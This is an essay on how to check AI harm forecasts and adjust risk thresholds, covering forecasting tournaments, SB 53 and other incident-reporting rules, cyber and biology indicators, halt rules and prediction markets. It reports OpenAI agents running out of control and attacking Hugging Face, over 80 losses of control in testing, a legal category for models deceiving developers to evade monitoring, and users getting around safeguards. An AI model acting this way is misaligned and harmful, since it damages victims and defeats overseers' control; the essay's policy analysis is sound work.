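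The Cato Institute pointed to the record of another commissioner, Graham Allison, who was also one of Lugar's 85 experts. In 1995 he warned of nuclear terrorism against American targets before the decade ended, unless there was a determined programme of action. In 2004 he thought a nuclear terrorist attack on America within ten years was more likely than not, and he repeated this in 2006, still with a ten-year period. A forecaster can honestly move the deadline, because a steady risk gives the same chance for every new ten-year period. But each forecast should then be judged separately, and each period without an attack should lower the next forecast a little. Allison's membership of both groups is also a reason not to treat the commission as independent confirmation of Lugar's survey.

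Because its warning might have helped prevent an attack, the commission could have given two conditional probabilities. For example, using invented figures, it could have forecast a 60% chance of an attack if fewer than half of its priorities earned at least a B by January 2010, and a 25% chance otherwise. Its report card shows that it was able to do the grading. Someone would also have had to review the forecast at its deadline. In 2009 Congress extended the commission's work by one year, so by the end of 2013 it no longer existed to admit an error or change its advice.

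### The 2022 tournament

Unlike the older forecasts, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had written rules, a record of each participant's forecasts and an organiser that intended to score them. From June to October 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts forecast risks from AI, nuclear war, climate change and disease. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

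The first accuracy results came out in September 2025, when 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises them. The largest surprises were about AI, and the table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
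|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Multiplying each column gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 in the experts' favour, but this treats the four results as independent. All four reflect faster progress in AI, so they amount to little more than one surprise. Outside AI, the experts expected too much change. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster forecast $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

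Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat a rule that predicts no change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. The same rule would have missed all four AI results, just as a forecast of no attack is wrong in a year when an attack occurs. The median of the group's forecasts was much more accurate, but even it did not beat a rule that extended existing trends.

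The institute also found no link between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about catastrophe by 2100. A few years of results therefore did not help identify whom to trust on existential risk.

The biological risk experts put the chance that disease causes human extinction by 2100 at about 1%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.012%, an 84-fold difference, although only seven of these experts answered the final survey. Yet Williams reports that the two groups gave fairly similar forecasts for specific routes to disaster, such as laboratory escapes and biological attacks. Some forecasters may not have checked their total against its parts, or the experts may have feared routes that nobody asked about. Either way, the record of laboratory escapes and attacks can't show which group is right about extinction, because both groups expect nearly the same record.

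Good resolution rules were therefore not enough. The organisers had not asked participants how each result would change their view of the larger risks, so a forecaster who had given an Olympiad gold medal a 2% chance could accept the error and keep the same estimate of the danger from AI. Participants also gave a single forecast that included their own guesses about future policy. Williams suggests asking for separate forecasts under different policies, and adding questions that resolve sooner, such as how many DNA suppliers screen their customers. No government had agreed to act on the answers, so no one had to reconsider a policy after the surprises about AI.

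More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is how many international public health emergencies will each have killed at least 10,000 people by then. Superforecasters and experts both forecast about two, so the count will be of little help in deciding which group to believe on pandemics.

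## Incident records and early signs that could settle a forecast

To resolve a harm forecast in December 2026, a judge would need a list of events to check it against. The official lists of AI incidents are mostly confidential, and the public ones are patchy. Cybercrime statistics go back further and are more complete, but they don't show whether the criminals used AI.

### What California collects

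Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. ETO's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law, which counts these events:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a catastrophic risk, in the law's sense of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, turns into actual harm
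- a developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

According to the legal database Counsel Stack, the reporting rules give a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. A report includes the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. Members of the public can send reports too, but the office only has to review those from developers.

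The public cannot request these reports, because the law exempts them from California's public records act. From January 1, 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor a yearly summary of "anonymized and aggregated information", which will not identify the models involved (CalMatters, 2025). A judge could therefore learn how many incidents there were but not whether they involved models above a threshold. The office could solve this without naming anyone by giving separate incident totals for models that had crossed one of their developer's thresholds and models that had not.

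The yearly totals also have two flaws. They cover incidents that the office has reviewed since its last summary, so a slow review could put an incident in the wrong year. The office may also let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's, even if that rule doesn't require reports to California. If several large companies switched, the state's count could fall sharply without any change in the danger.

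Large developers must also give the office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months unless they set another schedule. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the confidential portal for submitting them. A developer could include a dated harm forecast in these summaries, and the office could later compare it with the incident reports. The public would not see the result unless the office published it.

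### An attack that did not qualify

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Agents are models that can use software and act by themselves. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

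California said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*), probably because nobody was hurt. The law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. A forecast that used SB 53 reports as its leading indicator would therefore have missed one of the year's most alarming AI incidents.

A different definition of an incident gives a very different count. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI officials admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The lawsuit also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about. OpenAI says that it has published a technical report and an independent one, has notified the affected organisations, and is facing a problem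 that every major AI company has found. A court may eventually establish what happened each time, but 80 would still be a minimum. OpenAI learned about the Hugging Face attack from the victim, so it has probably missed other incidents.

A forecast that starts when a model is publicly released would not have covered this attack, because the models involved were still experimental. A forecast for a cyber threshold should start when the developer first runs a model with that ability, and should cover the developer's own accidents as well as crimes by customers.

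California may well change the definition. OpenAI has asked for a stronger law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*), and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the state should have adopted his broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024. A broader definition would give forecasters better data, but it would also immediately raise the number of reports. Anyone who registers a forecast of SB 53 reports should name the version of the law it uses and ask judges to keep counting by that version.

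*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines "incident" more broadly, to include events that could have caused harm but did not. It draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries and compares reporting systems on seven features, including how far a danger has to develop before anyone must report it. In aviation, NASA collects confidential reports of near misses from American pilots and air traffic controllers, removes the names, and puts individual reports in a searchable database. California could do the same for AI, publishing individual incidents rather than only totals while keeping company names secret.

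*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy and calls on California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The judges of a forecast would also need to see that information, and preferably the public would too. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, if outside organisations that test models report a danger, the law does not protect them from retaliation. These testers are among the few who could tell a judge that a developer's incident count was too low.

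### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has passed a similar law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states. A developer may have to report one incident to all three. If each state publishes only an anonymous total, adding the totals would count such incidents more than once. The states could avoid this by giving each incident a shared reference number.

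The EU defines a serious incident more broadly than California does. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The accompanying code of practice sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health or property. The Act covers harm that an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to, including a single death. If a chatbot's bad medical advice killed one patient, the EU's rules could apply while California's would not. But the Act does not require the AI Office to publish the reports, so the public may see less of this record than of narrower official ones.

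None of these laws can provide a baseline from before AI models became dangerous, and companies' voluntary disclosures don't provide one either. OpenAI described its incident response plans for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), but the institute found no information about a reporting framework at Google DeepMind. Forecasters who use these records will have to forecast changes from a 2026 or 2027 baseline.

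### Public incident databases

The AI Incident Database is open to anyone. Its editors work mainly from news stories and group reports of the same event into one incident. They recorded 233 incidents for 2024. Researchers fitted a statistical model to the database and projected that the yearly count will be six to eleven times higher by 2030, which would be growth of 43% to 62% a year over five years.

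The model assumes that incidents are independent and that the expected number grows by a constant factor each year, with a faster rate from about 2021. The researchers tested it by predicting 2022 to 2024 using only data from earlier years. The model did not always beat a simple rule that extends the recent average, but it did much better for 2024, when the count jumped. This is weak support for a forecast that runs to 2030, though most harm forecasts are tested less.

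Even a perfect forecast of this count would be a poor test of a threshold. A faked video and a fatal accident each count as one incident. One person compiled about half of the reports, so the count could fall if that person took a long break, and it should rise if journalists become more interested in AI. The projected range is also so wide that a real danger could go unnoticed. If ordinary growth multiplied the count by six and dangerous new abilities raised that total by half, the resulting ninefold increase would still be well within the range.

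The database could still be a useful indicator if forecasters narrowed the question. They could count only crimes that used AI and cost a named victim more than $1 million, look only at a fixed list of newspapers, and have two people classify each story independently. The total would miss many crimes, but in roughly the same way each year.

### What the cyber loss figures measure

The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion, or about $19,000 per complaint. Lukosiute and colleagues' estimate of worldwide harm, about $500 billion a year, is about thirty times as large. The gap exists partly because the FBI hears mostly from Americans and partly because some victims never complain. Anterola and colleagues treat the FBI figure as a lower bound for this reason.

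The two figures also measure different things. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 earlier estimates, then combined global spending on cybersecurity with surveys of British businesses and American individuals, both scaled up to the whole world. Their total includes direct losses, the cost of responding to attacks, and defence. It leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations, which are harder to measure.

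Including defence spending makes sense when measuring the cost of cybercrime, but it can distort a test of a threshold. Suppose companies fear a new AI model and spend an extra $50 billion on security, while criminals steal exactly as much as before. The estimate would rise by 10%, which would look like support for the threshold even if the fear was groundless. A harm forecast should use losses to victims and record defence spending separately.

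If complaints were independent, random variation would move the FBI's yearly count by only about 900, or 0.1%. Changes in victims' willingness to complain, or in online commerce, affect the count far more. The FBI series is still better than the worldwide estimate for detecting a trend, because the bureau collects it every year in much the same way. But the FBI publishes each year's figures the following spring, so losses for 2026 will not appear until 2027, and they will include more than three months before the first models crossed a proposed cyber threshold.

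CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, publishes a dated list of software flaws that attackers are known to have used. In recent years it has added roughly 200 flaws a year. Chance alone would move that number by about 14, so a rise to 300 would be very hard to explain as luck. The list does not show whether the attackers used AI, and CISA could change how quickly it adds flaws. But a forecaster could register a number for 2027 now and check it within days of the year's end.

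### The record since April 2026

Two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, crossed the threshold that Anterola and colleagues proposed. The thresholds companies declare are less consistent. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, because its earlier policy left the level undecided and the February 2026 version dropped the category. OpenAI did not declare its top cyber threshold met until September.

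The evidence that models can attack real systems is now strong. Ziosi's report describes models that have found and exploited previously unknown flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Evidence that criminals or foreign governments do more damage because of these models is much weaker. On November 18 Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told a House committee that malicious actors were using such advances to improve their abilities, including by scanning systems for weaknesses. His testimony, as reported in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026), included no number of attacks and no comparison with earlier years. The RAND question about a disruptive, AI-enabled attack by a state resolved as No on July 1, but that was less than three months after Mythos Preview appeared.

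The invented cyber forecast shows how little these eight months can settle. It gives the expected number of billion-dollar attacks over three years: three at baseline, nine if the danger is real and there are no safeguards, and four if it is real and there are safeguards. If no such attacks occurred from May to December 2026, the likelihood ratio for the danger relative to baseline would be 0.26 without safeguards and 0.80 with them. A 50% belief in the danger would then fall to 21% without safeguards, but only to 44% with them.

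Access to the models has been mixed, so neither figure quite applies. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and government agencies. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* recounts that the public got a related model, Fable, two months later with safeguards, and that officials worried users could get around them. A judge would need dates for each change in access and for any period when the safeguards failed. Developers have most of this information and could publish the dates without revealing how anyone got past a safeguard.

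### A week of outages

Even when a failure is obvious, AI's part in it may be unclear. Between November 11 and 17, 2026, technology failures hit at least seven large American organisations. The table combines details from Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) and ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

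| Date | Organisation | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| November 11 | Microsoft | A hidden defect in a network fix that it began installing in the summer |
| November 13 | Federal Aviation Administration | Cable replacement flooded an older system with data |
| November 16 | United Airlines | A system outage |
| November 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| November 17 | Apple | An internal update |
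| November 17 | Marriott | A technical issue |
| November 17 | National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance, including patches for flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites |

The aviation failure stopped flights across the country for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years. Many people suspected a cyberattack. The FBI's deputy director told the House committee there was "no indication whatsoever" of malicious activity. The government and most of the companies have said nothing links the failures.

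AI played an indirect part in at least one of the outages. It had helped find the PHP flaws, which led to urgent warnings in October, and Clayton said some of the NSA's systems did not come back up after the patching. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reports that banks gave a similar explanation for their outages. Microsoft says AI did not cause its outage, but it has not said what its network fix was for. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that "no one has fully explained anything" beyond saying that patches had caused outages.

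How many of these outages count as harm from AI depends on the rule. If only AI-enabled attacks count, the total is zero. A panel could instead estimate, for each outage, the chance that it would not have happened if AI were unable to find software flaws, and then add up the estimates. Estimates of 0.7 for the NSA, 0.2 each for JPMorgan and Microsoft, 0.1 for Apple and zero for the others would total 1.2. These numbers are invented, but they are a reasonable reading of the public evidence. A rule that relied on statements by senior officials could have counted the flight stoppage too, because the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that AI might be responsible. He later told Congress he was 98% confident that the failures had nothing to do with adversaries hacking American systems.

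Forecasters also have to decide beforehand whether to count damage from hurried repairs. This damage is a real harm from AI's ability to find flaws, and it may come sooner than damage from attacks. But the same patches may prevent attacks that would have done far more damage. Arun Sundararajan, also at New York University, told ABC News that detection had become dramatically better while correction had not sped up to match. If he is right, outages should become less common as companies get better at patching, even if the models keep improving. For a cyber threshold, it seems best to forecast attacks and repair failures separately and not use either as a measure of the other.

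The cluster is hard to interpret without a baseline. If large organisations had 200 independent failures of this size a year, about five weeks in each year would contain at least seven. If they had 25 a year, such a week would occur about once in 25,000 years. Marriott's login trouble probably belongs to a common kind of failure and the flight stoppage to a very rare one, so if they are counted together, how unusual the week looks depends on which kind the reader has in mind. Journalists also look harder for outages after the first big one. A count of failures above a fixed size, kept since 2020, would have helped establish a baseline.

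### Why biology will take longer

SecureBio expects cyber harm to appear before biological harm. A model that finds a weakness in software can write the attack code and use it immediately, because all the work happens on computers. In biology, a person has to obtain materials, find equipment and do physical work, and any of these steps can fail. Dangerous ability in biology is therefore likely to emerge gradually, without a single clear threshold, and to be harder to observe.

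Cybercrime produces hundreds of thousands of complaints a year, so chance has little effect on the total, but it is hard to tell what caused a change. Attempted biological attacks are so rare that, on Righetti's figures, even a perfect count would take about four years to give strong evidence against a doubling. A forecast for a cyber threshold set in 2027 could therefore be usefully judged by 2029, but one for a biological threshold probably could not.

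Coping well with cyber models would be weak evidence about whether the biological thresholds are right. Companies can repair software within days, but SecureBio points out that biological threats replicate by themselves and favour the attacker, so the world might still cope badly with an epidemic.

Biology does have signs that people could count, though different organisations hold the data.

| Sign | Who holds the data | What the public can see |
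|---|---|---|
| Results of laboratory trials with novices | Developers, research institutes and government testers | Full results for some trials, on no fixed schedule |
| Suspicious orders that suppliers of made-to-order DNA report | Suppliers and the police | No regular total |
| Dangerous requests that developers block | Developers | A few cases that companies choose to describe |
| Foiled plots | Police and intelligence agencies | Cases that reach court |
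| Small releases and unexplained illnesses | Hospitals, laboratories and health agencies | Outbreak notices, often without a known cause |

Trial results will probably come soonest, but they measure what people can do, not what anyone has tried to do. SecureBio's index, which combines several biology tests into one score, has the same limit. Some newer models also score lower on it than older ones in the same family because their developers have trained them to refuse dangerous questions. A forecaster using the index would have to decide whether to measure models with or without refusals. For a threshold that concerns ability, the version without refusals is the right one.

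Court cases are the best public record of actual attempts, because they have dates, evidence and a verdict. But they come late, and prosecutors may choose a lesser charge that doesn't mention a weapon. Reports of suspicious DNA orders would come much earlier, but their number would jump if a government made screening compulsory. Suppliers could reduce this problem by choosing a group of companies that already screen, counting reports by one fixed rule, and publishing the number per 10,000 orders. This rate would not reveal which orders they stopped or why.

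Police and intelligence agencies are the hardest sources to replace, since they know about plots that never reach court and have good reasons not to disclose them. Instead of publishing current figures, each agency could count the serious attempts it had found in the previous year, using a definition fixed in advance. It would deposit the count under seal every January, publish a hash of the file, and open the file after five years. The delay would make the count useless as a warning, but the people who set a threshold would know that someone would eventually check their forecast.

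## What a right or wrong forecast should change

Checking a forecast achieves little unless people have agreed what to do with the result. The body that set a threshold can keep it, raise it, lower it or reword it. If the threshold has triggered a halt, the parties can lift the halt or extend it.

### A response for each result

Suppose the parties to the invented cyber agreement have halted the training of stronger models. Models already above the threshold stay in use, so there are still attacks to count. For 2028, the forecast was 10 attacks costing $100 million to $1 billion each at baseline, and 25 if the danger is real and anyone can get such a model. If attacks are independent, a count of 13 or fewer is evidence of more than 20 to 1 against the danger, and a count of 20 or more is evidence of more than 20 to 1 for it. In January 2027, the parties could have agreed on these responses:

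| Result for 2028 | Response (invented) |
|---|---|
| 13 or fewer attacks, unprotected models in wide use | Raise the threshold and lift the halt |
| 14 to 19 attacks, unprotected models in wide use | Keep the threshold, extend the halt for a year and judge both years together |
| 20 or more attacks, unprotected models in wide use | Keep the threshold and extend the halt until providers have safeguards |
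| Any number, if every provider checked its customers' identities | Change nothing because of this count |
| Weaker models already caused billion-dollar attacks in 2027 | Lower the threshold |

If either forecast is exactly right, the count of billion-dollar attacks will clearly favor it about 86% of the time. Any decision to lift the halt would be provisional until that count is available in 2031.

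The choice of a 20-to-1 standard should depend on what each mistake would cost. Suppose a needless year of halting costs $200 billion, and lifting the halt would cost $1.8 trillion if the danger is real. Lifting it makes sense once the probability of danger falls below 10%, because 10% of $1.8 trillion equals 90% of $200 billion. Filters on dangerous questions might cost only $5 billion a year. If removing them risked the same $1.8 trillion loss, it would make sense only if the probability of danger were below about 0.3%. Starting from even odds, evidence of 9 to 1 against danger would be enough to end the halt, but removing the filters would take 360 to 1. A record without the predicted harm could therefore justify ending a halt long before it justified dropping cheaper safeguards.

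The parties have to agree on these numbers in advance because afterwards everyone will know which number suits them. A developer that lost customers during the halt would find reasons to argue that 15 attacks in a year is a low number.

How strictly to follow the rule is a separate choice. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that risk thresholds, which are limits on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm, should help to set capability thresholds but should not be the sole basis for any decision, because risk estimates are still so unreliable. A reasonable compromise is to make the agreed response the default and let the parties depart from it only by a recorded vote with published reasons.

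### What a miss discredits

A forecast can fail because the forecasters lacked skill, because their causal model of how AI capability leads to harm was wrong, or because the threshold was set at the wrong level. Only some of these failures are reasons to move the threshold.

The July 2025 biosecurity survey predicted that a model would match the best virologists later than one actually did. This was a failure of forecasting, so it is no reason to move a threshold. Active Site's trial probably exposed a faulty causal model, because AI systems that scored well on tests gave beginners little practical help. A result like that would require revising a threshold based on written tests, but one based on laboratory trials could stay the same.

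The best evidence against a threshold itself comes from comparing models on either side of it, and it counts however good the forecasters are.

Correct forecasts need the same scrutiny. If 25 attacks occur but the judges trace most of them to a war between two states whose hackers did not use AI, the forecast was right by luck and should not increase confidence in the threshold.

### A forecast that triggers the pause

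Abaluck would use the forecast to determine when a halt starts and ends. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasting models, which he calls evaluators, with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each evaluator would estimate the probability of particular disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the developer's current and planned research went ahead. A rule chosen beforehand would combine the risks into one figure, perhaps by taking the largest.

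If the forecast probability of disaster crossed a limit, the regulator would pause frontier development and human auditors would examine the developer's safety. Work would resume once the forecast probability of disaster, assuming resumption, had stayed below that limit for a fixed period. This restart rule is an advantage over most proposals for a halt, which are much clearer about how it begins than how it ends. But with a single limit for stopping and restarting, a forecast that hovered around it might interrupt research repeatedly. A lower limit for restarting would make this less likely.

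The larger difficulty is that if a regulator stops research because of a forecast of disaster, no one can find out whether the forecast was right. Abaluck proposes testing evaluators on more frequent events, such as release dates, the scores of unreleased models and security incidents short of disaster. One of his examples is AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview made the training code for a small neural network run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled human made it run about four times as fast. Evaluators could forecast the speed-ups that later models will achieve on larger systems, and people would know within months whether those forecasts were right.

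Writing in June 2026, Abaluck thought that proven human forecasters still beat the best models, so he wanted superforecasters to supplement the evaluators until the models caught up. The models have since more or less caught up on ordinary questions. In a contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 1.25 points in the spring and by 20.03 a year earlier.

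In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, though the human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close (2026, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*).

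Four of the ten professionals in Wilson's report still ranked above every individual bot. The choice of bots also matters, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12.08 points. An agency should therefore select evaluators by their record instead of pooling every available model.

None of this shows that AI systems can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, the skill a biological threshold requires. But they may be the first forecasters anyone could test for it, because the test needs answers to a thousand or so questions about unlikely events, and an AI system could answer them quickly. If the questions covered the coming year, the agency would have results a year later.

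### Limits on risk and on speed

Abaluck does not say where the limit should be, except that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals published in August 2026, proposes that each company keep the existential risk it poses below 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors with the same access as employees.

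A risk of 1% a month comes to about 11% a year, and three companies at that limit would together create a risk of about 30% a year. The AI Futures Project calls its own figure "enormously high" and contrasts it with American aviation, where the limit for a catastrophic failure is one in a billion per flight hour. It chose the figure as roughly what the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China. The two proposals measure different things, since people might survive a permanent loss of control to AI. Even so, one side would treat as an emergency a risk well below what the other would tolerate, though both are worried about AI. A halt agreement would therefore have to set this number itself, not leave it to its assessors.

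A promise to cap risk may conflict with a promise to limit delay. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) studies this conflict in a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. Without protection, the final model would carry 57 times the risk the cap allows, so safety research would have to halve the risk nearly six times. If a company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months for everything. The company can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured its productivity.

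A halt agreement should forecast safety progress as well as harm, because otherwise the parties could not tell after a year whether a second year would achieve anything. Gan also separates the danger of using existing models, which builds up over time, from the danger of creating stronger ones. A halt stops only the second, so an attack during a halt would not by itself show that the halt had failed.

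Regulators can also slow development without stopping it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that learns about a technology by scaling it up, which may be irreversible, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, and it may know things the regulator does not. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best worst-case guarantee comes from capping how far the company may scale up in each period and adjusting the cap as the regulator learns more. The company may scale up more slowly than the cap allows, and if a company that likes risk chooses to do so, society generally benefits too.

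Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, with a finite number of technology levels, this is the only such policy that a regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. This matters because people will doubt a rule fixed in advance if they expect the regulator to want to break it later. But the model does not determine where the cap should be, and good adjustments depend on the regulator having good information. A harm forecast could supply some of that information by specifying beforehand what the regulator will count and how much each result should move the cap.

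In their model, nobody can undo a technology once it has scaled up. This is nearly true of open-weight models, since copies stay in circulation after a regulator lowers the threshold. A halt agreement should therefore require stronger evidence for an open release than for one the developer can withdraw.

### Betting on harm

Prediction markets could also supply forecasts. In Empiricrafting's *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh ask AI developers, large technology companies and donors to fund markets on AI's impacts, mainly about jobs and what models can do. Sponsors would reward traders for keeping a market active, and traders would risk their own money on the outcome. Without such funding, few people trade in these markets. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* found that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up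 more than 80% of trading on Polymarket.

Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh say a good contract needs an outcome that anyone can check, a data series that will continue, a quantity too large for a trader to manipulate, and enough public interest. Harm contracts have trouble meeting several of these requirements. Any contract that depends on AI having "caused" something fails the first, so a market could not use the causal field in Abaluck's forecasts. It would have to cover all large cyberattacks and leave a panel to judge AI's share.

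Markets are also poor at pricing small risks. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a large human-caused epidemic occurs in 2028 costs 1.5 cents at the start of 2027. A trader who is sure that the true chance is 0.3% can bet against it, but this ties up 98.5 cents for two years for an expected profit of 1.2 cents. At 4% interest, the same money in a bank would earn about 8 cents. Unless the exchange pays interest on bets, nobody has a financial reason to correct the price, so a price of 1.5 cents could mean a risk of 1.5% or 0.3%. A large market on a rare attack would also let anyone able to carry out the attack profit from it. Markets are better suited to leading indicators with large totals, such as next year's reported cybercrime losses.

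### Two objections from opposite sides

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that experts put precise numbers on vague fears, and politicians turn those numbers back into something vague. Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described her view as techno-optimistic because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help however large the risk turns out to be, even if it is negligible.

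One reply is that someone who cannot estimate a risk also cannot be sure that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. Their argument is strong against a halt, which has serious downsides if the risk is negligible, but incident reporting is worth having either way.

Their objection is strongest against Abaluck's 10% figure, because no record could show whether such a forecast of extinction was right. It is much weaker against a rule that depends on counts of attacks. They accept forecasts of nearer milestones, such as test results and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. Forecasters can also build one on forecasts such as 25 cyberattacks in a year.

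The opposite objection is that a threshold exists to prevent harm, so it makes no sense to wait for harm before trusting it. The AI Futures Project wants forward-looking risk assessments because a judgement after the event is useless if a single failure is irreversible. Gan adds that a pause cannot make up for an earlier breach of the risk limit.

The safeguards or the halt should start as soon as a model crosses the threshold, without waiting for the forecast to come true. The forecast matters only later, when somebody proposes to change the threshold.

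People who worry about AI also fear, with reason, that companies and governments will use every year without serious harm to justify loosening the rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments "seems premature" in hindsight, partly because more powerful systems have caused no significant harm. Suppose the signatories had given a 10% chance of serious harm by 2026 and sceptics had given 1%. Someone who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be right would, after three years without serious harm, still give the signatories' forecast about a 48% chance, so the evidence only slightly favours the sceptics. Koh and Sanguanmoo's other reason, that continued scaling taught people a great deal, is better because it does not depend on the absence of harm.

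If models have been in wide use without safeguards for three years and caused no harm, that is evidence about them and weaker models, but not about the next generation. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a count of deaths from AI so far would suggest a tiny risk of extinction, but would describe current technology and not the systems that people fear. A rule can allow for this by letting the parties raise a threshold no higher than the level of the most capable model that has been in wide use without safeguards.

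A determined government could ignore that limit and cite the quiet years anyway. It could do the same without any forecast, as NASA's managers did when they cited earlier safe Shuttle flights. A published rule would at least let others see that the government had broken it.

### Who should write the forecast and who should judge it

People who know a lot about AI risk have a stake in how high the forecast is. Developers gain from low forecasts that help them avoid a halt, and Koessler and colleagues list the temptation to produce artificially low estimates as a main drawback of risk thresholds. But a developer may also like a high forecast, which makes its product sound powerful and can justify rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Regulators who predict disaster are less likely to be blamed if one happens, and they may get a larger budget. Campaigners need forecasts that support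 their position, whether they are calling for a halt or opposing regulation.

No single one of these groups should write the only forecast. Each could publish its own under the same rules, and the same judges could score them all. The official forecast, which governs the threshold, should come from assessors on long contracts with a public body, and part of their pay should depend on their logarithmic scores over several years. Developers would still take part because they have the best information, but their forecasts would not affect the threshold.

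The AI Futures Project would average the assessors' estimates with the same weights for every company, which makes it harder to favour any one company. But it warns that companies will press assessors to call their models safe, and that a government could use a subjective risk estimate to punish a company it dislikes. Limits on computing power are harder to abuse because they apply equally to everyone and auditors can check them.

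AI evaluators have a conflict of interest because the regulated companies build most of the best models. Abaluck would use several models of different origins and keep developers from learning which ones. An Anthropic model with access to OpenAI's code could leak trade secrets, so he would run the evaluators on isolated computers. Developers that deliberately hid important information could lose permission to train models, and could face criminal charges.

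OpenAI argues in a 2026 blueprint that democratic processes should decide the pace of AI, rather than any one company or interest group. This is right, but the necessary institutions hardly exist. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a frontier developer's proposed framework and found that policymakers would still have to build most of what the framework relied on, including the measurement methods, the threshold definitions and the bodies that assess models.

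### Smaller steps and older promises

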